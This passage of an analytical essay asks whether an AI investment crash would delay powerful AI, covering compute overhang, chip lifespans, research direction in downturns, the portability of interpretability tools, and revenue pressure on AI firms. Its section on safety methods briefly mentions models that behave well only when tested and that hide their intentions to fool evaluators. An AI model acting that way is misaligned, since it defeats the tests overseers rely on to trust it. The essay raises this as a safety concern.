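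A large fall in investment doesn't necessarily cause a long delay. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Grunewald accepted that transformative AI might arrive within five years of a 50% fall. In a footnote to the essay, he writes that corporate investment in AI seems to have fallen 49% from 2014 to 2015. That almost meets his definition of a winter, yet the usual histories don't count 2015 as one.

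### Overhang

The main objection to welcoming a delay is that AI might quickly make up the lost ground. Unused resources or methods could accumulate during the delay and create an overhang, which is capability that developers could gain quickly. For example, if chips keep improving while nobody trains larger models, laboratories could make several years' progress in a few months once training resumes. That would leave little time for safety researchers to study the intermediate systems or for society to get used to them.

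AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses whether AI developers would regain lost ground after a government limit on training compute. A rush would follow only if the limit ended suddenly or developers found a way around it, and they could then catch up to where they would have been. If they instead resumed at their old speed, a three-year pause would leave them permanently three years behind. The essay predicts something in between, because laboratories learn from each training run. A run ten times larger than any before it would probably go better if the laboratory had done a run of intermediate size a year earlier.

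Better models also speed up later progress by bringing in revenue, attracting researchers and helping with the research. A pause interrupts this, which makes full catch-up less likely. According to the essay, delayed, rapid progress is still worse than steady progress if the rapid progress comes when models are nearly dangerous. A year is more useful to safety researchers at that stage because they have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with.

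A crash meets these conditions less well than a legal limit does, because it has no set end date. Spending recovers as investors and lenders regain confidence, and the largest new data centres then take another two years to build. Laboratories also keep training models and learning in the meantime, although they lose some of the revenue and recruits that would have sped them up. *Cruxes for overhang* says that slowing AI by making compute more expensive would not create an overhang, and a crash has much the same effect by making capital more expensive. However, the paper leaves aside a sudden increase in funding, which might happen if investors returned all at once.

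Little historical evidence supports the idea of a rush. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event halted a technology, its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up. The closest he found was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, and significant progress resumed only in 1963, when drivers put jet engines developed for aircraft into cars. Speeds then rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend.

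Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. One is that bans are seldom fully lifted, which doesn't apply to a crash, but some of the others do. A pause dispels the excitement that brings in money and talented people. Investors may come back quickly, but researchers who have changed careers take longer to replace. The technology a field depends on may also stop improving. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so it had little effect on engine makers when drivers stopped setting records. But AI companies are among the main customers for advanced chips, and chip makers would have less to spend on research without them.

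A reader of AI Impacts objected that compute will keep getting cheaper whether or not the leading developers pause, and that compute may be what limits AI progress. If so, AI resembles the record-breaking cars more than it resembles most technologies in the sample. Still, a full catch-up looks unusual based on the search. Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a rate similar to or slower than before.

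Some people cite overhang as a reason to develop AI as fast as possible. They argue that if the most advanced AI always needs a large share of the world's compute, no breakthrough can suddenly put thousands of powerful systems to work, and people have time to adapt. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this argument. An AI that needed much of the world's compute might be clever enough to find far more efficient algorithms, and the same chips could then run a thousand such systems. There is plenty of room for efficiency gains, since a human runs on about as much power as a large light bulb and a modern data centre uses as much as a small city. Training also takes far more chips than running a single copy, so the end of a big training run frees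 hardware for many copies at once.

The supplement adds that people don't learn how to make AIs care about what their designers want just by getting smarter AIs sooner. Its argument about hardware matters more for comparing a crash with a boom. If a boom can also end in a sudden leap, avoiding a downturn does not avoid overhang, and only the additional leap that a downturn causes counts against it.

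### What three lost years would store up

The size of that leap depends on how much chips and software have improved and whether anybody has been using those improvements. Suppose chips improve 1.49-fold a year, the current rate according to Epoch AI, and software improves threefold a year. Researchers often combine the two as "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better software. For the same budget, effective compute grows about 4.5-fold a year (1.49 × 3), or 89-fold over three years.

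The table shows the size of the largest training run after three years of a ban, a crash or a boom, as a multiple of the largest run at the start. In the boom, spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year. In the crash, spending halves immediately and stays at that level until the recovery.

| What happens | Just before the recovery | Just after | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on new training ends, and spending returns to its old level | 1 | 89 | 89-fold |
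| A crash ends, and spending returns to its old level | 45 | 89 | 2-fold |
| A crash ends, and spending leaps to the boom's level | 45 | 3,800 | 86-fold |
| The boom continues | – | 3,800 | none |

After the crash, laboratories use improvements as they come, whereas during the ban all the improvements pile up unused. Only the return of spending therefore adds a jump after the crash. In theory, that jump could be almost as large as the one after a ban, but only if training budgets rose 86-fold overnight. The boom would have taken three years to raise them 43-fold. A recovery over several years would spread the increase out, and safety researchers would see the models in between.

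The 89-fold figure depends heavily on the rate of software progress, which nobody knows well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three separate estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, counting the methods that developers apply after the main training run. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. The gain built up over three years would be 26-fold if software improved twofold a year, and about 3,300-fold if it improved tenfold. The chip rate matters much less, since lowering it to 1.4-fold a year would reduce the 89-fold gain to 74-fold.

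Software might also improve more slowly if compute stopped growing. Ho describes experiments comparing the transformer with an older design called the LSTM. To match the transformer's performance, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute in a small training run and 26 times as much in a run 30 times larger. Part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be a few old ideas that help more as developers scale them up.

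This would slow measured software progress during a slump, leaving fewer unused improvements to produce a rush of progress afterward. But researchers might also find a design in those years whose full benefit appears only at a scale nobody could yet afford. When spending returned, capability would then jump by more than the increase in compute alone would suggest.

A downturn would delay new AI abilities more than the spread of existing ones. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Even at the lower rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $8 in three years. Some of the fall comes from competition between suppliers, which could weaken if some went out of business, and some comes from better chips and algorithms. A pause in developing new abilities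 would therefore do little to keep criminals from using the ones AI already has.

### What a crash leaves behind

The speed of a recovery also depends on how much of the boom's equipment is still useful when investment resumes. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, calls the British railway mania of the 1840s the largest technology bubble in history relative to the size of the economy. Railway shares fell by about 60% between 1845 and 1850. But nearly all the new lines were used, because fares and freight covered their running costs, and Britain came out of the crash with the best railway network in the world.

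The telecommunications boom of the 1990s left a glut of fibre-optic cable that took longer to absorb. Companies believed that internet traffic was growing about tenfold a year, when it was only doubling. Smith (2025) reports in *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* that they laid more than 80 million miles of cable across the United States, and that 85–95% of it was still unused four years after the crash. But the cable remained usable, and other companies bought it cheaply and used it for decades. The underground ducts, which had accounted for much of the original cost, also made it easy to add better cable later.

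AI chips don't last nearly as long. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, although companies spread the cost over five or six in their accounts. Heat and electrical stress wear them out, and new models make them obsolete. At the rate of improvement reported by Epoch AI, a new chip offers 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as one bought three years earlier, so the old one should be worth about 30% of its original price even if it still works. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by SpaceDaily, expected a steeper loss of 85–90% within three to four years.

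The cost of electricity can make an old chip worthless before it breaks. In a data centre with limited power, each old chip uses electricity that a new one would turn into more work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), also by Kshirsagar, reports that the rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from early in the boom, had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10 by December 2025. He expected newer chips to make H100s uneconomic to run at any rent in data centres short of power.

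GPU rents rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, for a 35% rise in H100 rents between January and October. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. In mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while suppliers were advertising a typical rate of $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). H100 rents were still climbing in late November, while AI shares were falling (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Older chips have also benefited from the software released with each new generation, which speeds them up, according to analysts cited by Fortune (2025).

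These prices show that old chips remain valuable while customers want more compute than the industry can supply. An investment crash would probably turn that shortage into a surplus, so the rise in rents during a price crash is weak evidence of what chips would fetch in a deeper one. The rise does suggest that Kshirsagar's shortest estimates are wrong for anyone who can put the chips to use.

Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, told Transformer that data centres designed for training AI are poorly suited to storage and most ordinary computing. Many are also in remote places with cheap land and electricity, which slows their responses to users. A reader replied that a signal can cross the United States and back in less than a tenth of a second, while a chatbot takes about half a second to begin its answer. If that is right, remote data centres could still run existing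 models for the public, provided enough people were willing to pay.

Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions at University College London, argues that none of this is infrastructure. Railways and telegraphs gave every business access to new markets. An AI data centre makes a product and sells it over the internet, which already exists, so she compares it to a very expensive steel plant. Her distinction matters most for the wider economy, because AI laboratories could still use a bankrupt data centre, just as a steelmaker can use a bankrupt competitor's plant. These data centres are too specialised to attract other buyers, so AI laboratories are the natural ones.

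The counterclaim is that a crash could help the laboratories that remain. Transformer suggests that a company with enough money and conviction could buy compute for "cents on the dollar" and perhaps speed up its research. If the price of compute fell by 70%, a laboratory whose budget fell by half could buy about 1.7 times as much compute as before, though the effect on its research would depend on how its researchers used it.

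But a change of owner doesn't create new chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. A fall in orders would slow or end that growth. A few laboratories could gain for a year or two by taking over failed rivals' machines, but then they would need new ones. Princeton CITP adds that the companies with the power, cooling and expertise to run second-hand chips are largely the same ones that would be selling them. Transformer itself concludes that a crash would probably delay the most powerful AI overall if it frightened off ordinary investors.

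After a bust, the buildings and power equipment around the chips may stay useful longest. Kshirsagar cites a McKinsey projection that about 60% of spending on AI infrastructure over five years will go on computing hardware, 25% on power and cooling, and 15% on construction. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks long-distance transmission lines would be useful after a bust, and that new power plants might be too if other customers needed the electricity. A laboratory could install the latest chips in empty buildings with working power connections instead of waiting two years for a new site. In this respect the boom resembles the fibre glut, which makes a quick recovery more plausible.

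### How much a hurried recovery would have to add

Whether a delay is worth having depends on how much danger each extra year removes and how much a rushed recovery adds back. Nobody has measured either, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If each year of preparation cuts the remaining risk of a disaster by 5%, three years leave 0.95³, or about 86%, of the original risk. To cancel this gain, a hurried recovery would have to raise the remaining risk by about 17%, because 0.86 × 1.17 is roughly 1.

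The break-even point depends on how much each year of delay reduces the risk. If each year cuts it by only 2%, perhaps because safety researchers have lost their funding or credibility, a 6% increase in the remaining risk is enough to cancel three years of delay. At 10% a year, it would take a 37% increase. Longer delays are much harder to cancel. With Kokotajlo's 15 years at 5% a year, the recovery would have to more than double the remaining risk.

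*Cruxes for overhang* gives good reason to doubt that every year is equally useful, as these calculations assume. Suppose a crash adds three years while models are still fairly weak, and each of those years cuts the risk by 2%. The recovery then removes one year of work on nearly dangerous models, which would have cut the risk by 10%. The three early years lower the risk to 94% of what it would have been without the crash, but losing the late year raises it by a ninth, to about 105%. A downturn can therefore add two years overall and still leave people slightly less safe. If the recovery is gradual enough to keep that late year, the same downturn cuts the risk by 6%.

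## How research changes direction when funding falls

A downturn could change what AI researchers work on as well as slow them down, although estimates of the delay usually assume that AI afterward would work much as it did before. A company racing to release its next transformer has little reason to risk trying a different design. If the race stopped, some of its researchers might try one.

The campaigner Remmelt Ellen made this argument in 2025, in a comment under the LessWrong post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*. Another reader had pointed out that AI companies can cut their spending on training quickly, while data centres that run models for customers need years of use to pay for themselves. A slowdown would therefore leave a surplus of cheap compute. This concerned Ellen, who expected that the chips would last at least three more years, managers would stop pressing for new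 products, and many of the remaining researchers would have decided that enlarging transformers was a dead end. Free to follow their curiosity, these researchers might invent new architectures (basic designs for a neural network) that need less compute and data.

One reader in the discussion instead expected a vicious circle in which investors leave, laboratories focus on cutting costs, models stop improving and more investors leave. Another thought that rich companies and individuals would keep paying for research without expecting much profit, as Bell Labs once did. Ellen doubted that anyone would spend $600 billion a year that way. She is probably right, but a search for new architectures could cost far less.

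### Do companies explore more in a slump?

Economists have a reason to expect the effect that Ellen describes. *Heterogeneous Innovation and the Antifragile Economy* (Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming, 2019) models a company that chooses between a familiar method and a new one. The new method is more likely to fail at first, but if it succeeds, the company learns that it is better. A failure costs less in a slump because the company has fewer sales to lose.

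Suppose a company's successful product earns $100 million in a boom and $50 million in a slump. The company's familiar method of developing products succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40% chance of success at first and, if it works, a 70% chance the next time. If it fails, the company goes back to the familiar method. Trying the new method lowers the chance of success now by 10 percentage points and raises it in the next period by 8. In a slump followed by a boom, the experiment costs an average of $5 million now and brings in $8 million later, so it is worth doing. In a boom followed by a slump, it costs $10 million and brings in $4 million.

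This depends on the company expecting a recovery. If it expects the slump to last, the experiment costs $5 million and brings in only $4 million. An AI winter, in which people stop believing that demand will return, could therefore discourage experiments that companies would be more willing to run during a short investment crash.

Manso and his co-authors tested the model on the patents of 1,893 American manufacturers from 1958 to 2008. They compared the mix of technologies in each company's new patents with the mix in its patents from the previous five years. When an industry's output fell by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its companies' patents moved 0.12 to 0.18 standard deviations further from their usual fields. But research spending also fell, by 0.10 to 0.31 standard deviations. Spending on unfamiliar methods can therefore fall even when their share of the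 budget rises. If a laboratory cut its research budget from $10 billion to $4 billion and doubled the share for unfamiliar methods from 10% to 20%, its spending on them would fall from $1 billion to $800 million.

The shift towards new fields was about twice as strong in companies with good credit ratings as in those with poor ones. Manso and colleagues add that few managers keep speculative projects going when bankruptcy threatens. In AI, this makes Alphabet more likely to pursue unusual research during a slump than a company struggling to repay its debts. Manso and colleagues' measure of exploration counts anything new to the company, so a laboratory that copied a rival's established technique would appear to be exploring.

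Startups show the opposite pattern. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American startups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2004. Those first funded when venture investors were busiest went bankrupt more often. But those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Investors seem to have taken bigger risks rather than simply backing worse companies.

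Booms might attract money because there are more good ideas around, so the two economists also looked for increases in funding that new ideas hadn't caused. They used earlier fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established businesses but draw on many of the same investors, and found the same pattern. In related work on financing risk, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain that investors avoid the most innovative startups when they fear that later rounds of funding won't come.

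During the AI boom, investors have already funded many new laboratories that have yet to release a commercial product. A crash would threaten many of them. It might lead wealthy companies to do more exploratory research, but the total amount could easily be lower than if the boom had continued.

### Neural networks after the second winter

The best historical case for Ellen's claim is the neural network. Researchers almost abandoned neural networks in the late 1960s, and according to Olazaran (1993), nearly 20 years passed before they reconsidered them. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's errors to adjust each of its connections. Enthusiasm for neural networks returned just before the second AI winter began.

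Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987. He had financial support from Canada's national science council and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), according to Sandusky (2024) in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*. Yann LeCun spent a year working with Hinton before joining Bell Labs. By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques, and at one point the networks read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States.

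The same approach did badly on larger, more complicated images. By the late 1990s most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation, although psychologists and companies looking for credit card fraud still used it. Many researchers preferred support vector machines, which classify data by finding the widest gap between categories. These required less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind them.

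In a lecture called *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton showed students the record of two bets made in 1995 between Larry Jackel, who led a research group at Bell Labs, and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand in theory why big neural networks worked so well on large datasets, and he lost. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks, and he lost too.

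In 2004 CIFAR began a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were early members, and CIFAR's *Our Story* mentions neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists among the other members. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. The researchers didn't have to produce anything that would sell. According to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*, the institute funds programmes for five years at a time and usually renews them at least once, mainly with money from governments and donors.

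When Timothy B. Lee took an AI course at Princeton in 2008, the lecture and textbook still gave him the impression that neural networks had become a backwater. His Understanding AI article, *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, describes how the computing power and data that neural networks had lacked came from outside the field.

The computing power came from graphics chips made for video games, which contain many small processors that draw different parts of a picture at the same time. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a system that let programmers use these chips for other work. Few people wanted it at first, and Nvidia's shares had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008. But backpropagation, like drawing a picture, splits easily into small calculations that can run at the same time, so the chips turned out to be very good at training neural networks.

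Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later Stanford, supplied the data. In 2007 she began building ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images, though she was hardly thinking about neural networks at the time. One mentor told her she had taken the idea too far. Li and a graduate student calculated that labelling the images with help from Princeton undergraduates would take more than 18 years. Workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks finished the job in two years, but the project nearly used up her laboratory's money.

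Li then used part of the collection for an annual competition. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, but barely improved in the second year. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two gaming chips. Each program could make five guesses per image, and all five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

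### Would it happen faster next time?

AlexNet came from a neglected line of research, which fits Ellen's argument, but the winter did little to cause that neglect. Backpropagation was already popular when the winter began, and most researchers left neural networks after the winter ended, because other methods worked better. A few continued because they believed in the idea and someone funded them.

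AlexNet's architecture wasn't new either. It was a convolutional network, the type LeCun had developed to read handwriting. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. In their slides for the course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues blame the long wait on computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small. The networks were also too small, and researchers had set their starting values badly. More freedom for researchers would not have solved the shortage of computing power and data.

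One reader of Lee's article concluded that the sceptics had been right at the time, because the parts didn't work until someone could combine them. It is also easy to remember the one neglected method that succeeded and forget the others that stayed neglected for good reason.

The long wait for neural networks to succeed may be a poor guide to the next downturn. In the 1990s researchers lacked the machines and data to make them work. After an AI crash, the machines and data would already exist, so a better method could succeed within months. AlexNet shows how suddenly this can happen. It beat the previous year's ImageNet winner by about ten percentage points after two years of slow progress. But a design that ran badly on the leftover chips might still have to wait for new hardware, as neural networks did.

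### Learning why a method stalled

In the late 1990s, many people thought backpropagation had failed because it couldn't make good use of many layers. Anyone who believed this could reasonably have dismissed deep neural networks for good. But if the real obstacles were slow computers and small datasets, the method was likely to come back once those improved.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that if language models fail to reach general intelligence, safety researchers should work out why before deciding whether the next method is "the real one". Otherwise they could raise the same alarm about every new method, or ignore the one that deserves it. People can say of any promising form of AI that it will soon be good enough to improve itself and will then quickly surpass humans. They usually learn what was missing only later, as they did with expert systems.

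The essay assumed that language models were improving only slowly outside programming. Readers disputed this at once, and one argued that companies would be able to train models with another 100 to 400 times as much compute by around 2030. The advances of 2026 show that progress has not stalled overall.

This also weakens Ellen's argument, which relies on researchers losing faith in transformers. If debt or high interest rates caused a crash while transformers were still improving, many researchers would use the cheap chips to train more transformers. The essay accepts that an AI bubble could burst even if the technology transformed the economy, in which case the failure of a business would not be evidence that the technology had failed.

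### Whether safety methods would still work

A change of architecture matters for safety because researchers designed many safety tools for transformers. This is especially true in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the calculations inside a model to explain its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that most of this research had covered just three families of models, and that nobody knew how well its methods would work on others. A November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still finds that researchers have developed and tested their methods mostly on transformers.

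In a transformer, a mechanism called attention calculates weights for how much each word should draw on the words before it, and researchers can inspect those weights. Two rival architectures, Mamba and RWKV, instead update an internal state as they process each word. Barez and colleagues list basic questions about such models that studies of transformers haven't addressed, including how the models store information in that state and how to trace cause and effect through its updates. Some researchers are building new tools to study these models, such as *LaTIM* (2025), which measures how words influence one another inside Mamba.

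Many interpretability studies look at which single word a model is about to produce. Diffusion language models instead produce many words at once and complete the answer over several rounds. A researcher who wants to know whether such a model will answer "yes" or "no" to a dangerous request may therefore need a new way to measure its response.

Even changes to the transformer can make models harder to study. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which each layer sends its input to a few of its many smaller networks, called experts. Researchers often alter one signal inside a model to see how the output changes. In these models, the alteration can also change which experts later layers use, so it is hard to separate the signal's own effect from the effect of using different experts. Developers adopted this design during the boom, so booms can also produce architectures that are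 harder for safety researchers to study.

Several methods do carry over, with varied results. Researchers have adapted steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal activity, to Mamba and RWKV. They have also adapted ways of editing stored facts and of reading a model's developing prediction at each layer. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) used circuit analysis to look for the components responsible for a behaviour in Mamba-2, and found more than one set that could explain it. Several explanations can fit the same behaviour in transformers too, so this doesn't make Mamba harder to understand than a transformer.

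A new architecture could also be easier to understand. Mamba stores information about earlier input in a state of fixed size, which might give researchers fewer places to search. Some researchers are designing models to be understandable from the start, for example by removing most of the connections inside a transformer. But the researchers in Ellen's scenario would be looking for efficiency, and an efficient design would not necessarily be easier to understand.

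If interpretability tools stopped working, safety researchers would lose less than if those tools had been reliable. Barez and colleagues find that current methods leave many behaviours partly unexplained and are hard to use on the largest models. Developers could still use behavioural tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. But these tests don't reveal why a safeguard failed, and they can miss a model that behaves well only because it is being tested. Without interpretability tools, developers would have to rely more on behavioural tests, which are the ones a deceptive model is best placed to pass.

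Training methods might not carry over either. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* discusses a hopeful result on keeping language models that cheat on tasks from becoming malicious more generally. An OpenAI employee took the result as a sign that alignment is solvable. The essay is more cautious, because future AI may not use language models at all. Today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which gives developers human concepts to build on when teaching a model how to behave. A system that learned mainly by trial and error might give them much less to build on.

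Customers provide some protection against this, since few will pay for a system they can't steer. But Ellen's scenario depends on researchers being free from pressure to sell products. That freedom would make them more likely to find a new architecture, but less likely to discover early that nobody could control it.

### When AI systems do the exploring

Ellen's argument is about human researchers, but AI systems now do research too. Barez and colleagues describe agents that choose their own tools and run experiments to explain how another model works. If a model's output includes a claim that it ignores gender, an agent could check whether the model has recorded a person's gender internally, then alter that record to see whether the model's answers change. The agent, rather than a human, would choose which parts of the model to examine.

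A laboratory that dismissed half its researchers would not necessarily halve its research output. If the cost of work done by AI agents kept falling fivefold a year, a laboratory that halved its budget for agents could buy two and a half times as much work from them a year later. But testing a new architecture also takes compute for training.

AI agents could make neglected ideas easier to pursue. Neural networks survived their unpopular years because people like Geoffrey Hinton were willing to spend decades on them. With agents and cheap chips, one researcher could test a dozen unfashionable designs at once. Outsiders might not notice this work, since they would see only layoffs and shrinking budgets.

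Agents might also help safety researchers adapt their tools to a new architecture, although the early evidence is mixed. Barez and colleagues report that one current tool for reading a model's internal activity gave agents no clear advantage over studying the model's answers alone. Agents that work only from answers could start testing a new architecture as soon as it appeared, but a model whose answers hid its intentions could fool them.

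## How the need for revenue changes what surviving companies build

Once investors stopped paying for growth, most AI companies would need revenue from customers to fund their research, including research driven by curiosity. They would have to change their products to suit those customers.

When investors demand higher returns, companies also favor projects that bring in money sooner. Suppose an AI laboratory must choose between an advertising feature that will bring in $100 million in one year and a research project that will bring in $300 million in five. To compare them, it divides each sum by (1 + d)^t, where d is the annual return its investors demand and t is the wait in years. If investors demand 10%, the feature is worth $91 million today and the research $186 million. If they demand 40%, the feature is worth $71 million and the research only $56 million. The higher required return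 is enough to make the laboratory choose the feature over the research, even if its managers are no greedier than before.

In December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace the number of users as the company's most important measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), he asked employees to consider a project's effect on revenue before going ahead with it, and said most projects should look about six months ahead. Some long-term investments will continue, including the use of AI to develop drugs.

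The memo came during a difficult period for OpenAI. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reports that the company had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted from investors, and was on course to burn through $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast in February. But OpenAI still had more than $130 billion in reserves at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, enough for almost three years at that rate. Brockman was preparing the company to go public in 2027, a plan that predates the autumn sell-off.

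### Google after the dot-com crash

Google is the best-known case of impatient investors changing a technology. In a 1998 paper, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, predicted that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Within five years, ads brought in nearly all of Google's revenue.

In *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, a chapter of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff (2018) blames the change at Google on the dot-com crash. When technology shares collapsed in April 2000, some of Google's investors threatened to withdraw their support, and its leading venture capitalists thought the founders were moving too slowly. Late that year, the founders told their small advertising team to find ways to make more money.

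Google already used records of people's searches and clicks to improve its search results. It now used them to sell ads as well. It gave the best position on the page to the ad with the highest expected income, which is the price per click multiplied by the estimated chance of a click. If an ad is priced at $1 per click and 1% of viewers click on it, Google earns an average of 1 cent each time it appears. An ad priced at 50 cents that 4% of viewers click on earns 2 cents, so it gets the better position. The more Google knew about people's behaviour, the better it could estimate these chances. Zuboff calls the data that a company collects beyond what it needs to improve its service "behavioral surplus", and argues that the financial emergency gave Google an excuse to exploit it.

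Google's *Form S-1* (2004), the prospectus for its first public share sale, shows how quickly the business grew:

| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss | Share of revenue from ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $0.2 million | –$6.1 million | – |
| 2000 | $19.1 million | –$14.7 million | – |
| 2001 | $86.4 million | $7.0 million | 77% |
| 2002 | $347.8 million | $99.7 million | 92% |
| 2003 | $961.9 million | $105.6 million | 95% |

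The prospectus supports Zuboff's claim that Google needed money. Google ended 2000 with $19.1 million in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover about 15 more months of losses at that year's rate. But it had introduced its first ads in the first quarter of 2000, before the April collapse. Zuboff mentions these early ads, so her argument depends on what Google did with its users' data afterwards.

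### Was the crash to blame?

*Profit over Privacy*, a history of online advertising, gives a different account of how the industry came to track people. The advertising company DoubleClick built its tracking system during the dot-com boom. Google's early ads relied instead on the words in a search, so someone planning a trip to Yellowstone National Park might see ads for nearby campsites, whatever else they had looked at online. By this account, Google showed that online advertising could thrive without surveillance.

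Google turned to surveillance only after it had become rich. After it went public in 2004, investors expected it to keep growing, but search ads' share of online advertising had stopped rising. Social networks such as Facebook were also starting to sell ads based on personal information. Google completed its $3.1 billion purchase of DoubleClick in March 2008. A year later it began choosing ads based on the websites people had visited, and it turned this on by default.

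The two accounts are partly compatible. Google could estimate which ads would do well from records of past clicks, without building a profile of each user. The crash may have pushed it to exploit those records, and shareholders' demand for growth may later have pushed it to profile users. The accounts disagree about whether Google was already targeting individuals in the early 2000s. Zuboff says in her book that it was, but in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* she describes Google as using the data to match ads with keywords, which is closer to the rival account.

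The dot-com crash weakened DoubleClick but not its tracking system. Two-thirds of its clients went bankrupt or cut their advertising, yet it delivered more targeted banner ads in each of 2001 and 2002 than in any year before the crash. A private equity firm bought the company in 2005 for about a tenth of its peak value, and a stronger company that had survived the crash later acquired it, along with the tracking system.

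Other critics question how much harm the advertising does. Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, argues that nobody can separate a "surplus" from harmless data, because the same click can improve both search results and ads. He also thinks advertising has limited control over people, because they have only so much to spend and an advertising company can't guarantee sales to all its clients at once. The writer Cory Doctorow (Boing Boing, 2020) thinks Zuboff overestimates how well technology companies can control minds, and he sees the danger in monopoly. If the dominant search engine gave wrong answers, people would believe them because they had nowhere else to look. If he is right, an AI industry with few surviving companies would be dangerous even without any advertising.

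Google's history is limited evidence about AI. It shows that a company's leaders can abandon a public objection to a source of income within a few years, but not how often this happens, since many dot-com companies closed and people remember Google because it succeeded. It also doesn't show that a crash is necessary, because DoubleClick built its tracking system in a boom and Google adopted profiling while making large profits. Google adopted profiling even though its founders had prepared for pressure from shareholders five years earlier. In the prospectus, they had promised to put the long term first, and they had created a class of shares with ten votes each to keep control of the company.

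### Advertising in chatbots

Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reports that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and that by the end of August the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. The tests began eight months before technology shares peaked. The ads appear only in the free version and the cheap "Go" subscription, which together cover most users. In early December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion, but Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, reports that she extrapolated it from a single day, Cyber Monday, when online shops advertise heavily.

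Battelle (2026), who wrote a book about Google's rise, concludes in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* that OpenAI's story is different. One difference is how much each company spends relative to its ad revenue. In 2001, Google's ads brought in five times its capital spending of $13.1 million. OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, about an eighteenth of the cash it is likely to burn. Ads could matter much more later. In April, OpenAI told investors to expect $100 billion a year from ads by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). That would be more than a third of the $280 billion in total revenue it was forecasting for 2030, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*.

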